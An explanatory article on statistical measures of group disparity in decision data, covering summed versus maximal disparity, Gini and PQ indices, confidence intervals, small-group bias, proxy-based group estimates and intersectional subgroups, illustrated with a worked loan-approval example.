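P has the larger maximum and Q has the larger sum. P would have to approve 20 more people to bring every group up to P's highest rate, and Q would have to approve 36 more to do the same with its own. Here the sum ranks P and Q in the same order as the number of people affected, but it does not always do so. If P had approved 50% of one group and 30% of the other three, its sum would still have been 0.60, because the absolute differences are the same whether one group is held back or one group is privileged. Yet P would have needed 60 extra approvals instead of 20.

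### Datasets with different numbers of groups

Unlike a single disparity, the sum can exceed 1. With twelve groups it can reach 36, when everyone in six groups has the favourable outcome and nobody in the other six does. Duong and Conrad's paper on privacy defines a discrimination measure as a number from 0 to 1, so the sum does not meet its definition. Their paper on multiple protected attributes allows any real number.

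The sum also tends to grow with the number of groups, which makes it a poor basis for comparing datasets. Duong and Conrad calculated both the sum and the maximum for their three datasets. Dividing their sums by the number of pairs gives the averages below.

| Dataset and attribute | Groups | Pairs | Summed disparity | Average disparity | Maximal disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 5 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.097 | 0.17 |
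| COMPAS, race | 6 | 15 | 1.89 | 0.126 | 0.27 |
| Bank, job | 12 | 66 | 4.81 | 0.073 | 0.25 |

The Bank dataset has the most discrimination by the sum, the second most by the maximum and the least by the average. When Duong and Conrad added as many synthetic records as there were real ones, Bank still had the largest sum (1.83) but the smallest maximum (0.09). They attribute the contrast to Bank's larger number of groups.

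Some of those groups exist only because of how the data was recorded. The twelve jobs in Bank include "unknown", which adds eleven pairs to the sum. In the loan dataset, if the lender's form had divided C into two groups of 50 applicants, each with 15 approvals, the rates would be 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The maximum would still be 0.20, but the sum would rise from 0.40 to 0.70 and the average would fall from 0.133 to 0.117, even though the lender's decisions would be the same.

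Weighting by group size is one way around this. Žliobaitė suggests a weighted sum as an alternative to the maximum but does not give a formula. One reasonable version multiplies each pair's disparity by both groups' shares of the applicants, adds the results and doubles the total. This is the average gap between the group rates of two applicants drawn at random, where the same person may be drawn twice. For the loan dataset it is

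2 × (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.0875,

and it stays at 0.0875 when C is split in two.

The drawback is that small groups barely affect the weighted sum. If a lender approves half of 990 applicants from one group and none of 10 applicants from another, the maximal disparity is 0.50 and the weighted sum is about 0.01. A measure meant to protect minorities should probably not work this way, but chance differences in small groups can inflate both the unweighted sum and the maximum.

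### The Gini index and a measure of sparsity

Economists measure inequality of income or wealth with the Gini index, which also adds up the differences between all pairs. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) applies it to groups. Its formula adds |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i and j, where rᵢ is the rate of group i, and divides by 2k times the total of the rates. The sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini index equals the summed disparity divided by k times the total of the rates. For the loan dataset it is 0.40/(3 × 1.20) = 0.111.

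Because of this division, multiplying every rate by the same number leaves the index unchanged. If the lender had approved 5%, 4% and 3% of the groups, the sum would have been 0.04 and the maximum 0.02, but the Gini index would still have been 0.111. The index therefore has the same advantage as a ratio when the favourable outcome is rare, and the same weakness of depending on which outcome the analyst counts. The refusal rates of 50%, 60% and 70% have a Gini index of 0.074, although the sum and maximum of their differences are the same as for the original approval rates.

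Sheng and colleagues prefer the PQ Index, which comes from research on sparsity, the degree to which a few large numbers dominate a list. The version they analyse most closely divides the mean rate by the root mean square of the rates (the square root of the average squared rate) and subtracts the result from 1. For the loan dataset, this gives 1 − 0.400/0.408 = 0.020. The index is 0 when all rates are equal and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/√k, when only one of the k groups has a rate above 0.

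Sheng and colleagues argue against the maximal disparity because it depends only on the two extreme groups, whereas the Gini and PQ indices depend on all of them. For the two lenders above, both indices are higher for Q, as the sum is. The Gini index is 0.083 for P and 0.115 for Q, and the PQ Index is 0.018 for P and 0.026 for Q. They also prove that the PQ Index is never larger than the Gini index, and that the three measures limit one another among lists of rates with the same sum of squares. Among such lists, the measures cannot differ without limit, but they can still rank two lenders differently, as they do for P and Q.

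The new indices are harder to explain than a difference between two rates. An auditor can tell a lender that C's approval rate is 20 points below A's, but a PQ Index of 0.020 has no comparable meaning in terms of applicants.

### Reasons for preferring the maximum

Žliobaitė advocates reporting the maximum, "based on personal conversations with legal experts", but does not give the experts' reasons. In their paper on multiple protected attributes, Duong and Conrad repeat the recommendation on the same authority, though their own definition lets the user choose between the sum and the maximum. This is weak support for reporting the maximum as a general rule.

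There is a plausible argument for using the largest difference, however. A person who complains of discrimination usually compares their own group with a better-treated one, and equal treatment among the other groups does not answer that complaint. The average can be small even when one group is treated much worse than the rest. If a lender approves half of the applicants in each of eleven groups and nobody in a twelfth, the maximal disparity is 0.50, but the average over all 66 pairs is 5.5/66 = 0.083, which is below the 0.1 that many researchers regard as acceptable.

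Duong and Conrad also liken minimising the summed disparity to utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total welfare, and minimising the maximal disparity to the philosopher John Rawls's view that society should care for its least well-off group. The calculations are similar, since utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and Rawls looks at one extreme, but a disparity measures the gap between two groups rather than the welfare of either.

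*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) provides definitions for testing the comparison. An egalitarian wants groups to be as equal as possible. The Rawlsian maximin rule makes the worst-off group as well off as possible and allows inequality that benefits that group. Suppose every loan is worth the same to its borrower, and the lender can choose among four policies.

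| Policy | Rates of A, B and C | Loans | Lowest rate | Summed disparity | Maximal disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 50%, 40%, 30% | 170 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Cut all to C's rate | 30%, 30%, 30% | 120 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Raise all to A's rate | 50%, 50%, 50% | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Raise all unequally | 70%, 45%, 35% | 220 | 35% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A utilitarian would choose the unequal increase because it provides the most loans. Under maximin, raising everyone to A's rate is best, but the unequal increase is still better than the present policy because C's rate rises from 30% to 35%. The summed and maximal disparities are both egalitarian measures. They rank the unequal increase last and rate cutting all groups to 30% the same as raising them all to 50%.

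The comparison with Rawls works better if the number of loans is fixed. With 170 loans for 400 applicants, the lowest group rate cannot exceed the overall rate of 42.5%, and can equal it only if every group has that rate. The policy that is best for the worst-off group is then the one closest to parity. But this does not favour the largest pairwise difference over the sum, because both are zero at parity. Fixing the number of loans does not help the comparison with utilitarianism either, since a utilitarian who values all loans equally is indifferent to how the 170 are distributed.

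Sheng and colleagues connect the Gini index with Rawls, although its numerator is the same summed disparity that Duong and Conrad call utilitarian. An analyst should therefore not use these labels to choose between the sum and the maximum.

### Levelling down

Cutting every rate to 30% is an example of levelling down. The lender would refuse 40 more people from A and 10 more from B, nobody from C would gain a loan, and both disparities would fall to zero. Refusing all 400 applicants would also bring both to zero. The Gini and PQ indices do not guard against levelling down, since they too are zero whenever all groups have the same positive rate.

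Philosophers have long used such cases against egalitarianism. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites Derek Parfit's version of the objection, that reducing inequality is not desirable if it only lowers the better-off group to the level of the worse-off one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problem is common in machine learning, because many fairness methods reward smaller gaps regardless of how the gaps shrink.

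Some cases of levelling down are easier to defend. If staff had approved 40 of A's applicants out of friendship, ending the practice would take away loans that those applicants had no claim to. Refusing loans to A could also help C indirectly, for example if both groups were bidding for the same houses. A lender could not infer either defence from the disparity alone and would need separate evidence.

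*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach an acceptable rate, not the same rate. If the minimum approval rate were 40%, the present policy would fail because C's rate is too low, and the lender could comply by approving ten more people from C. Cutting every group's rate to 30% would put all three below the minimum. However, somebody has to justify the 40% figure, whereas parity needs no such number.

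*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a way to keep the goal of equality while setting a floor for each group, equal to the rate the group would have had without any fairness requirement. In the loan dataset, the floors would be 50%, 40% and 30%, so an equal rate would have to be at least 50%, and the lender would have to make at least 30 more loans. If it had money for only 170, it would have to give up either equality or the floor for A.

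The paper also objects to treating the decision itself as the benefit. A loan that a borrower cannot repay may leave them worse off, so raising a group's approval rate does not always raise its welfare. This objection applies to the four policies above as much as to the disparity measures, and it cannot be settled with the loan dataset, which does not record repayment.

### What software computes

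Fairlearn's "demographic parity difference" is the highest group rate minus the lowest, so it equals the maximal disparity. An optional setting instead compares each group's rate with the overall rate and returns the largest gap. For the loan dataset, the default result is 0.20 and the optional one is 0.125, the gap between C's rate of 30% and the overall rate of 42.5%. Both settings return zero only when all groups have the same rate.

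The function calculates rates from a model's predictions. To measure a dataset, an analyst can supply the recorded outcomes in place of the predictions.

*DemographicParityDifference*, for the machine learning library PyTorch, and tidymodels' *demographic parity*, for the statistical language R, also return the largest gap by default.

A single figure suits automatic monitoring, but it doesn't show which groups are furthest apart or what their rates are. The textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a model on invented hiring data, and the model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. Fairlearn reports the largest difference, 0.12. For this reason, the chapter recommends looking at the full list of group rates when exploring data.

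FairDo, Duong and Conrad's Python package for altering datasets, has separate functions for the sum, the average and the maximum. For one protected attribute, its general function uses the sum by default, so it returns 0.40 for the loan dataset, while Fairlearn returns 0.20. For several attributes, the code uses the maximum by default, but the accompanying description lists the sum as the default.

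## Estimating a disparity from a sample

The loan dataset gives a disparity of 0.20 between A and C. This figure is exact if the 400 records are all the decisions the lender made in a year and the question is what the lender did that year. It is an estimate if the records are a random sample from a file of many thousands of decisions. It is also an estimate if the records are the whole file but an auditor wants to assess the lender's way of deciding, which would have produced slightly different counts with another year's applicants. In both of these cases, each group has an unknown population rate, which the rate in the records estimates.

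The standard formulas treat each record as an independent draw from one unchanging process. This assumption is doubtful if a couple's joint application appears as two records, if the lender changed its rules halfway through the year, or if one loan officer handled nearly all of C's applications.

### The estimate and its margin of error

Statisticians call the observed rates plug-in estimates, because the analyst puts observed shares into the definition in place of the unknown probabilities.

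If the lender's process approves each member of a group with probability p, the observed rate among n members has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent groups add up, so the standard error of the difference, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_C(1 − p_C)/n_C ).

The true rates are unknown, so the analyst uses the observed ones. For A and C this gives a standard error of √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) = 0.058. In large samples the estimate approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve around the true difference, and 95% of such a curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval, called a Wald interval, is therefore 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.058, or about 0.09 to 0.31. About 95% of large samples give an interval that contains the true difference.

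| Difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.10 | 0.060 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| B minus C | 0.10 | 0.067 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| A minus C | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.09 to 0.31 |

The records are good evidence that A's rate is higher than C's, but they are not enough to tell whether the gap is 10 points or 30. They are consistent with parity between A and B, but also with a gap as large as the one measured between A and C.

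The smaller group usually contributes most of the uncertainty. If the rates stayed the same, 100 more records from C would lower the standard error for A and C from 0.058 to 0.048, whereas 100 more from A would lower it only to 0.054. Halving the standard error takes four times as many records from both groups. The error is also smaller when the sample is a large part of a finite file. If the records were a random half of each group's applications, and the question concerned only those applications, the interval for A and C would shrink to about 0.12 to 0.28.

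Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, derived a confidence interval for the ratio of two rates. They used the delta method, which approximates a curved function such as a ratio with a straight line near the estimated value. C's rate divided by A's is 0.60, and the method gives an interval of about 0.40 to 0.80. In a German credit dataset, Besse and colleagues found a ratio of 0.77 between applicants of different origin. That is under the four-fifths benchmark, but the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be on either side. In the Adult data, the ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.36, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.39, which is entirely below the benchmark.

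### Why chance inflates the absolute difference

If a lender approves every applicant with a probability of 30%, regardless of group, and an auditor has records of 50 people from each of two groups, the sample approval rates will usually differ by chance. Over many samples the signed differences average out to zero, but the absolute differences do not, because none of them is negative. The signed differences are approximately normal, so the average absolute difference is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors. The standard error is √(2 × 0.21/50) = 0.092, so the expected disparity is about 0.073, although the true disparity is 0. In about a third of such samples the disparity would be 0.10 or more. With 5,000 people in each group, the expected disparity falls to 0.007.

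*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proved that several common summaries of group differences are biased upward in this way. One is the average distance of the groups' figures from their mean. With two groups, this is half the statistical disparity, so the proof also covers the disparity. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a set of absolute values is at least the absolute value of their average.

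The bias shrinks as the true gap grows relative to the standard error. With 50 people per group and true rates of 30% and 35%, the expected sample disparity is about 0.085, while the true disparity is 0.05. The gap between A and C is 3.5 standard errors, so nearly every sample would show A ahead, and the bias is negligible. The bias is much more serious with many small groups.

Lum and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the estimated squared standard error from the square of the measured difference, because on average that square exceeds the square of the true difference by the squared standard error. For A and B this gives 0.10² − 0.060² = 0.0064, and the square root is 0.08. For A and C the corrected gap is 0.19. If the subtraction gives a negative number, they set it to zero. Taking the square root reintroduces a little bias, so the correction is only approximate.

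Bootstrapping, a popular way to get an interval, can make the bias worse. The analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the records at random, with replacement, and recalculates the disparity each time. The records already contain chance variation, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues showed that a resampled rate has almost twice the variance around the true rate that the original rate had. If the analyst bootstraps the absolute difference between A and B, the lower end of the 95% interval will be just above 0, so parity will wrongly appear to be ruled out. It is safer to find the interval for the signed difference first. For A and B, that interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the interval for the absolute difference runs from 0 to 0.22.

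### Testing for a difference

The p-value from a significance test is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The assumption of equal rates is called the null hypothesis. By convention, analysts reject it when the p-value is below 0.05.

Žliobaitė lists the test for a difference in proportions for comparing two groups. It divides the difference by its standard error to give z. Only the gap between A and C is significant, with a z of 3.46 and a p-value of about 0.0005. For A and B, z is 1.66 and p is 0.10, and for B and C, z is 1.49 and p is 0.14.

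With more than two groups, the chi-square test checks all the rates at once. It compares the observed counts with those expected under parity, which are 85, 42.5 and 42.5 approvals and 115, 57.5 and 57.5 refusals. For each of the six counts, the analyst squares the gap between observed and expected and divides by the expected count. For A's approvals this is (100 − 85)²/85 = 2.65. The six results sum to 11.25. When three groups have equal true rates, the total exceeds 5.99 in 5% of samples, so the analyst rejects parity at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.004. The test shows that at least one group differs, but not which one.

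Statistical significance does not measure the size of a gap, as Žliobaitė points out. If two groups, each with 100,000 people, had rates of 50% and 49%, z would be 4.5. That is stronger evidence of a difference than the loan dataset gives for A and C, although the gap is only one percentage point. With ten people per group and rates of 50% and 30%, z would be 0.9. US courts also use tests of this kind, but a significant result shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Žliobaitė treats rejecting the null hypothesis as proof of discrimination, which does not follow, since the applicants may differ in income or credit history.

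A failure to reject does not show parity either. Suppose the lender's true rates for A and B are 50% and 40%. With 200 and 100 applicants, an auditor would get a significant result in only about 38% of repeated samples and would miss the 10-point gap in the rest.

This makes some audit rules too easy to pass. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether every group's rate equals the overall rate and issue a "certificate of fairness" if they cannot reject that hypothesis. Their intervals are more accurate than bootstrapped ones and much faster to compute. But if A and B were the only groups, the lender would get a certificate, and a lender that supplied less data would get one more easily.

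Besse and colleagues describe a test that puts the burden of proof on the decision-maker. Its null hypothesis is that the ratio of rates is at or below some limit, such as 0.8, and the decision-maker passes only if the data show that the ratio is higher. A small sample therefore makes it harder to pass. The same approach works for differences if someone first chooses a tolerance. To show with a 95% interval that two rates near 50% are within 0.05 of each other, an auditor would need about 770 people in each group, even if the measured gap were zero.

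### A test that adapts to group size

The Wald interval is unreliable for small groups. Suppose the lender also had five applicants from a fourth group, D, and refused them all. D's observed rate is 0, so its estimated variance, 0 × 1/5, is also 0, and the interval includes no uncertainty about D's approval rate. Against the 42.5% rate of the other 400 applicants, the Wald interval for D's difference is −0.47 to −0.38. Yet a lender that approved each member of D with 42.5% probability would refuse all five about 6% of the time.

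Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, deal with this by switching methods:

1. The analyst picks a group and sorts everyone into four cells: approved and refused members of the group, and approved and refused people outside it.
2. If every cell holds at least 30 people, the analyst calculates the Wald interval for the group's rate minus everyone else's.
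3. If any cell holds fewer than 30, the analyst uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (a distribution describing what is plausible before seeing the data) and updates it with the counts.
4. If the 95% interval from either method excludes zero, the group's rate differs significantly from everyone else's.

In the loan dataset all the cells are large enough, though C's 30 approvals only just qualify.

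| Group | Rate | Everyone else's rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| B | 40% | 43.3% | −0.03 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| C | 30% | 46.7% | −0.17 | −0.27 to −0.06 |

The test finds A favoured and C disadvantaged, and reaches no finding on B.

The Bayesian method treats the four cells as a multinomial sample, like rolling a four-sided die of unknown weighting once for each person. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution over the possible weightings. By default, Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior, under which every weighting is equally plausible. Adding 1 to each count then gives the parameters of the updated distribution, the posterior. A computer draws many weightings from the posterior, calculates the difference in rates for each, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences, leaving a 95% credible interval. For D, the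 interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.04. It includes zero, so five refusals are not enough to show a disadvantage.

Ferrara and colleagues compared the two methods on the decisions of a model trained on the Adult dataset, which includes "Other" as a race category.

| Group | People | Wald interval | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
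| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the group of two, the Wald and bootstrap intervals are both far too narrow. The bootstrap fails because resampling two identical outcomes always gives the same outcomes. For the larger groups, the methods nearly agree. The switching point of 30 is a rule of thumb, but its exact value seems to matter little. Across all groups and 20 random training/test splits of the Adult data, the procedure found 1,159 violations with a minimum cell size of 1, 1,098 with a minimum of 10, and 1,097 with a minimum of 30. Some of the extra violations at the lowest setting are probably false alarms from the Wald interval.

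The 20 divisions also show that a fixed cut-off can be unstable. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a rule that flags any gap above 0.1 flagged one in about half of the divisions, whereas the adaptive test gave the same result in all of them. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed under 0.1 but was statistically significant. The test cannot show whether such a gap matters.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range of sizes the "no-power zone". Where 90% of people get the unfavourable outcome, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the test can detect a disadvantage. This limit follows from the flat prior. If the lender refuses all n members of a group, the upper end of the credible interval for the group's favourable-outcome rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/(n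 + 1)). This first falls below everyone else's rate of 10% at n = 35. At the loan dataset's refusal rate of 57.5%, the minimum is six people. Where half of all people get the unfavourable outcome, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals.

The flat prior treats approval rates of 90% and 10% as equally plausible, even where approvals are rare, so the credible interval for the two girls in Adult extends much further above zero than below it. The prior also makes the test too likely to find an advantage. If 90% of people are refused and a group's only member is approved, the interval for the group's rate starts at 16%, so the test would classify the group as favoured, though chance alone would produce this result one time in ten. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training records. With these, the upper end of the interval for the two girls fell between 0 and 0.04 instead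 of at 0.488, so for very small groups the prior largely determines the result.

### Samples that do not represent the population

Standard errors measure only random variation. If the lender provides a skewed selection of files, more records selected the same way will narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

An auditor can draw twice as many records from C as its share of applicants would justify without biasing the disparity between A and C, because each group's rate is calculated separately. This would change the overall rate, however, and can change comparisons of one group with everyone else. Sampling by outcome distorts the rates within each group. If the auditor received every approval but only one refusal in ten, A would have 100 approvals and 10 refusals, and C would have 30 and 7. The rates would be 91% and 81%, and the disparity would be 0.10 instead of 0.20.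 The odds ratio would still be 2.33, which is a reason to prefer it for data collected this way.

If the auditor knows how the sampling worked, weights can correct the distortion. Each record's weight is the number of people it represents, so each refusal in this example would have a weight of 10. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the general formula for a group: the total weight of the members for whom an event occurred, divided by the total weight of all members. In that paper, the event is that a model's set of predicted answers contains the right one, but the same formula works for a favourable outcome.

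A sample may also need weights within a group. Suppose half of C's 100 sampled applicants applied at a city branch, which approved 20 of them, and half at a rural branch, which approved 10. If 80% of all C's applicants use the rural branch, C's weighted rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%. If A's sample needs no correction, the disparity rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

Researchers often leave the weights out. The Adult data have a weight column, but Lum and colleagues dropped it before training their model, as earlier researchers had done. Unweighted rates from Adult describe the people in the file and may differ from the rates in the US population of the time.

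Surveys also tend to select people in clusters, such as households in the same district. Neighbours resemble each other, so 400 people from ten districts give less information than 400 chosen independently, and the usual standard error is too small. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review of health research, recommends estimating the variance with methods that account for the clusters. It also advises keeping each cluster entirely in either the training data or the test data, since a random split puts neighbours in both and can make a model look better than it is.

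*Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) shows that conventional survey sampling can give larger errors for some ethnic groups than for others. Its remedy, modelled on the American Community Survey, is to choose how many people to contact remotely and how many to visit so that every group's error is likely to stay within a set tolerance at the lowest cost.

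### When group labels are missing or guessed

An auditor may have a complete and representative dataset that does not record anyone's group. US lenders may collect applicants' race and ethnicity for mortgages, but not for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Auditors often estimate the missing labels with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each racial or ethnic group.

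Assigning everyone to their most probable group discards information, so Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues recommend using the probabilities as weights (*De-Biasing the Bias*, 2024). An approved applicant with a 30% probability of belonging to C then counts as 0.3 of an applicant and 0.3 of an approval for C.

The weighted estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the group column is missing for the 300 applicants from A and C, but the auditor knows the group make-up of the two districts where they live.

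| District | From A | From C | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 160 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| South | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

In the North, each applicant has an 89% probability of belonging to A, so A gets credit for 80 of the 90 approvals. In the South, A gets credit for a third of the 40 approvals. A's estimated approval rate is 46.7% and C's is 36.7%, a disparity of 0.10, half the true figure.

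The error arises because the method assumes that A and C have equal approval rates within each district. If the lender actually approved 83 of A's applicants in the North and 17 in the South, A's applicants did better than C's in both districts, and the estimate misses that part of the gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) proves that the weighted estimate is accurate in large samples if outcome and group are independent among people with the same proxy information, such as the same district. It also proves that the estimate is too low if the advantaged group does better than the disadvantaged group among such people, and too high if it does worse.

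An auditor cannot check this without the labels, but can test how much it might matter. Wastvedt and colleagues show that the error in a group's rate depends on how far the group's probabilities are off, on average, among approved people and among refused people. In the example, the average probability of belonging to C is 28% among approved applicants, where C's true share is 23%, and 37% among refused applicants, where its true share is 41%. The auditor chooses a plausible range for each error, calculates the corrected rates and reports the highest and lowest results, which are reliable only if the chosen ranges contain the true errors.

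Without such assumptions, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that many different disparities fit the data equally well, however many records there are, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. For two groups, they give exact formulas for the smallest and largest of these disparities. If a share a of a district's applicants belongs to group A and the lender approved a share r of the district's applicants, the share who are both in A and approved is at least a + r − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a and r.

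In the North, A has between 70 and 90 approvals, and in the South it has between 0 and 40. A's total is therefore between 70 and 130, and C has the rest of the 130 approvals. If A has 70 approvals, its rate is 35% and C's is 60%, and if A has all 130, the rates are 65% and 0%. A's rate minus C's can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.65, so the district data do not show which group the lender favoured.

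Better proxies narrow the range. If 195 of A's applicants and 5 of C's lived in the North, the rest lived in the South, and the lender approved 100 people in the North and 30 in the South, the difference would be between 0.125 and 0.275. The auditor could then be sure that A had the higher approval rate without knowing any individual's group.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on US mortgage applications, which record race, to compare its ranges with the true disparities. They took 14,903 applications from white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, hid the race column, and used county, income or both as proxies. All the ranges contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. Using income as well as county narrowed the ranges little. By also assuming that approval patterns change gradually with income, they could conclude that white applicants' approval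 rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but they could not tell how large any gap was. Sampling error was small, so more applications would have barely narrowed the ranges.

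## Combined protected attributes and small groups

Most datasets record several protected attributes. Suppose the lender's form also asked for each applicant's sex, and the 400 decisions divide as follows.

| Group | Women approved | Men approved | Group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50% |
| B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40% |
| C | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30% |
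| All | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 42.5% |

Women and men have the same overall rate, so an analyst who looked only at sex would find parity. But women are 20 points ahead of men in B and 20 points behind them in C. Women in C have the lowest rate in the table.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in the 1980s for the idea that disadvantages can combine in this way. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) summarises the idea as sexism and racism together being able to harm Black women by more than the sum of their separate effects.

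### Subgroups or separate attributes

Duong and Conrad define two measures of disparity for datasets with multiple protected attributes. The subgroup measure treats every combination of attribute values as a group and takes the sum or maximum of the disparities between all pairs of groups. It leaves out combinations that don't occur in the data, since an empty subgroup has no rate. The separate-attribute measure takes the sum or maximum of the disparities within each attribute, and then the sum or maximum of those results.

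When the maximum is taken at every step, the loan dataset has a subgroup measure of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Its separate-attribute measure is 0.20, the larger of 0.20 for group and 0 for sex.

Duong and Conrad use a table of four people, one for each combination of age and sex, to show how much measured disparity can differ between treating the attributes separately and combining them.

| Age | Man's outcome | Woman's outcome |
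|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 0 |
| Young | 0 | 1 |

Half of the old people and half of the young people have the favourable outcome, as do half of the men and half of the women. Both attributes have a disparity of 0, so the separate-attribute measure is 0. Each subgroup contains one person, so its rate is either 100% or 0%, and the subgroup measure is 1.

The maximal subgroup disparity is never smaller than the separate-attribute maximum. The women's rate is an average of the rates of the three subgroups of women, weighted by their sizes, and the same is true of every other group, so all group rates lie between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. Foulds and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a measure based on ratios. An auditor who has shown that no two subgroups are more than 0.10 apart does not need to check each attribute as well. Checking only the separate attributes is not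 enough, because the subgroups can still be further apart, as in the four-person table.

Looking at one attribute at a time can also make the wrong group appear disadvantaged. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of university admissions, adapted from a well-known medical dataset.

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
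| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Gender A has the higher rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has lower rates. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The disparity by gender is only 0.05, in favour of gender B, while the largest gap between subgroups is 0.24.

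### The price of subgroups

The four-person table also shows the main weakness of the subgroup measure. A subgroup with one member always has a rate of 0% or 100%. Even if coin tosses had decided the four outcomes, the measure would be 1 unless all four tosses came out the same, which happens one time in eight.

Larger subgroups have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a probability of 30%, so that the true disparity is 0. The maximal disparity picks out the luckiest and the unluckiest group, and these are further apart when there are more groups to choose from. The expected maximal disparity, by the normal approximation, is:

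| Number of groups | 50 people in each group | 1,000 people divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The middle column shows the effect of having more groups. The right-hand column is closer to what happens when an analyst adds a protected attribute to a dataset, because the number of records stays the same while the groups become smaller and more numerous. With 20 groups, a perfectly even-handed lender would appear to have a wider gap than the one between A and C.

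The summed disparity is inflated too. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the observed rates of two groups and pᵢ and pⱼ are their true rates, Jensen's inequality gives

E|rᵢ − rⱼ| ≥ |pᵢ − pⱼ|,

where E denotes the average over all possible samples. Every pair's disparity is therefore too large on average, or at best correct, and adding up the pairs adds up the errors. With ten groups of 50 people and a true rate of 30% everywhere, the expected sum is 45 × 0.073 = 3.3 instead of 0. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.073 for any number of groups, so the average disparity is inflated but does not get worse as groups of a given size are added.

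The largest observed disparity overestimates the true maximum on average, because it is at least as large as the observed disparity between the two groups that are truly furthest apart, which is itself too large on average.

In the COMPAS data, race has six values, age three and sex two, and 34 of the 36 combinations occur. The separate-attribute measure compares 19 pairs of groups, and the subgroup measure compares 561 pairs of subgroups. Duong and Conrad report a disparity of 30% by attribute and 100% by subgroup. A disparity of 100% means that everyone in one subgroup had the favourable outcome and nobody in another did, which is much easier to explain by each subgroup having only a handful of people than by how large populations were treated.

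Lum and colleagues measured the inflation by simulation. They divided 5,000 simulated people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, gave the groups true values spread evenly up to 0.9, and drew a random result for each person. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and compared six measures of the disparity between groups with their correct values. The measures included the highest group value minus the lowest, the ratio of the two, the variance and an inequality index from economics. All six were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

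The error therefore distorts comparisons between attributes. Lum and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 15 age groups and 40 languages, where an analyst would tend to find more disparity by language even if the true variation were the same for both. The separate-attribute measure has the same problem, because taking the maximum across attributes favours the one with the most small groups.

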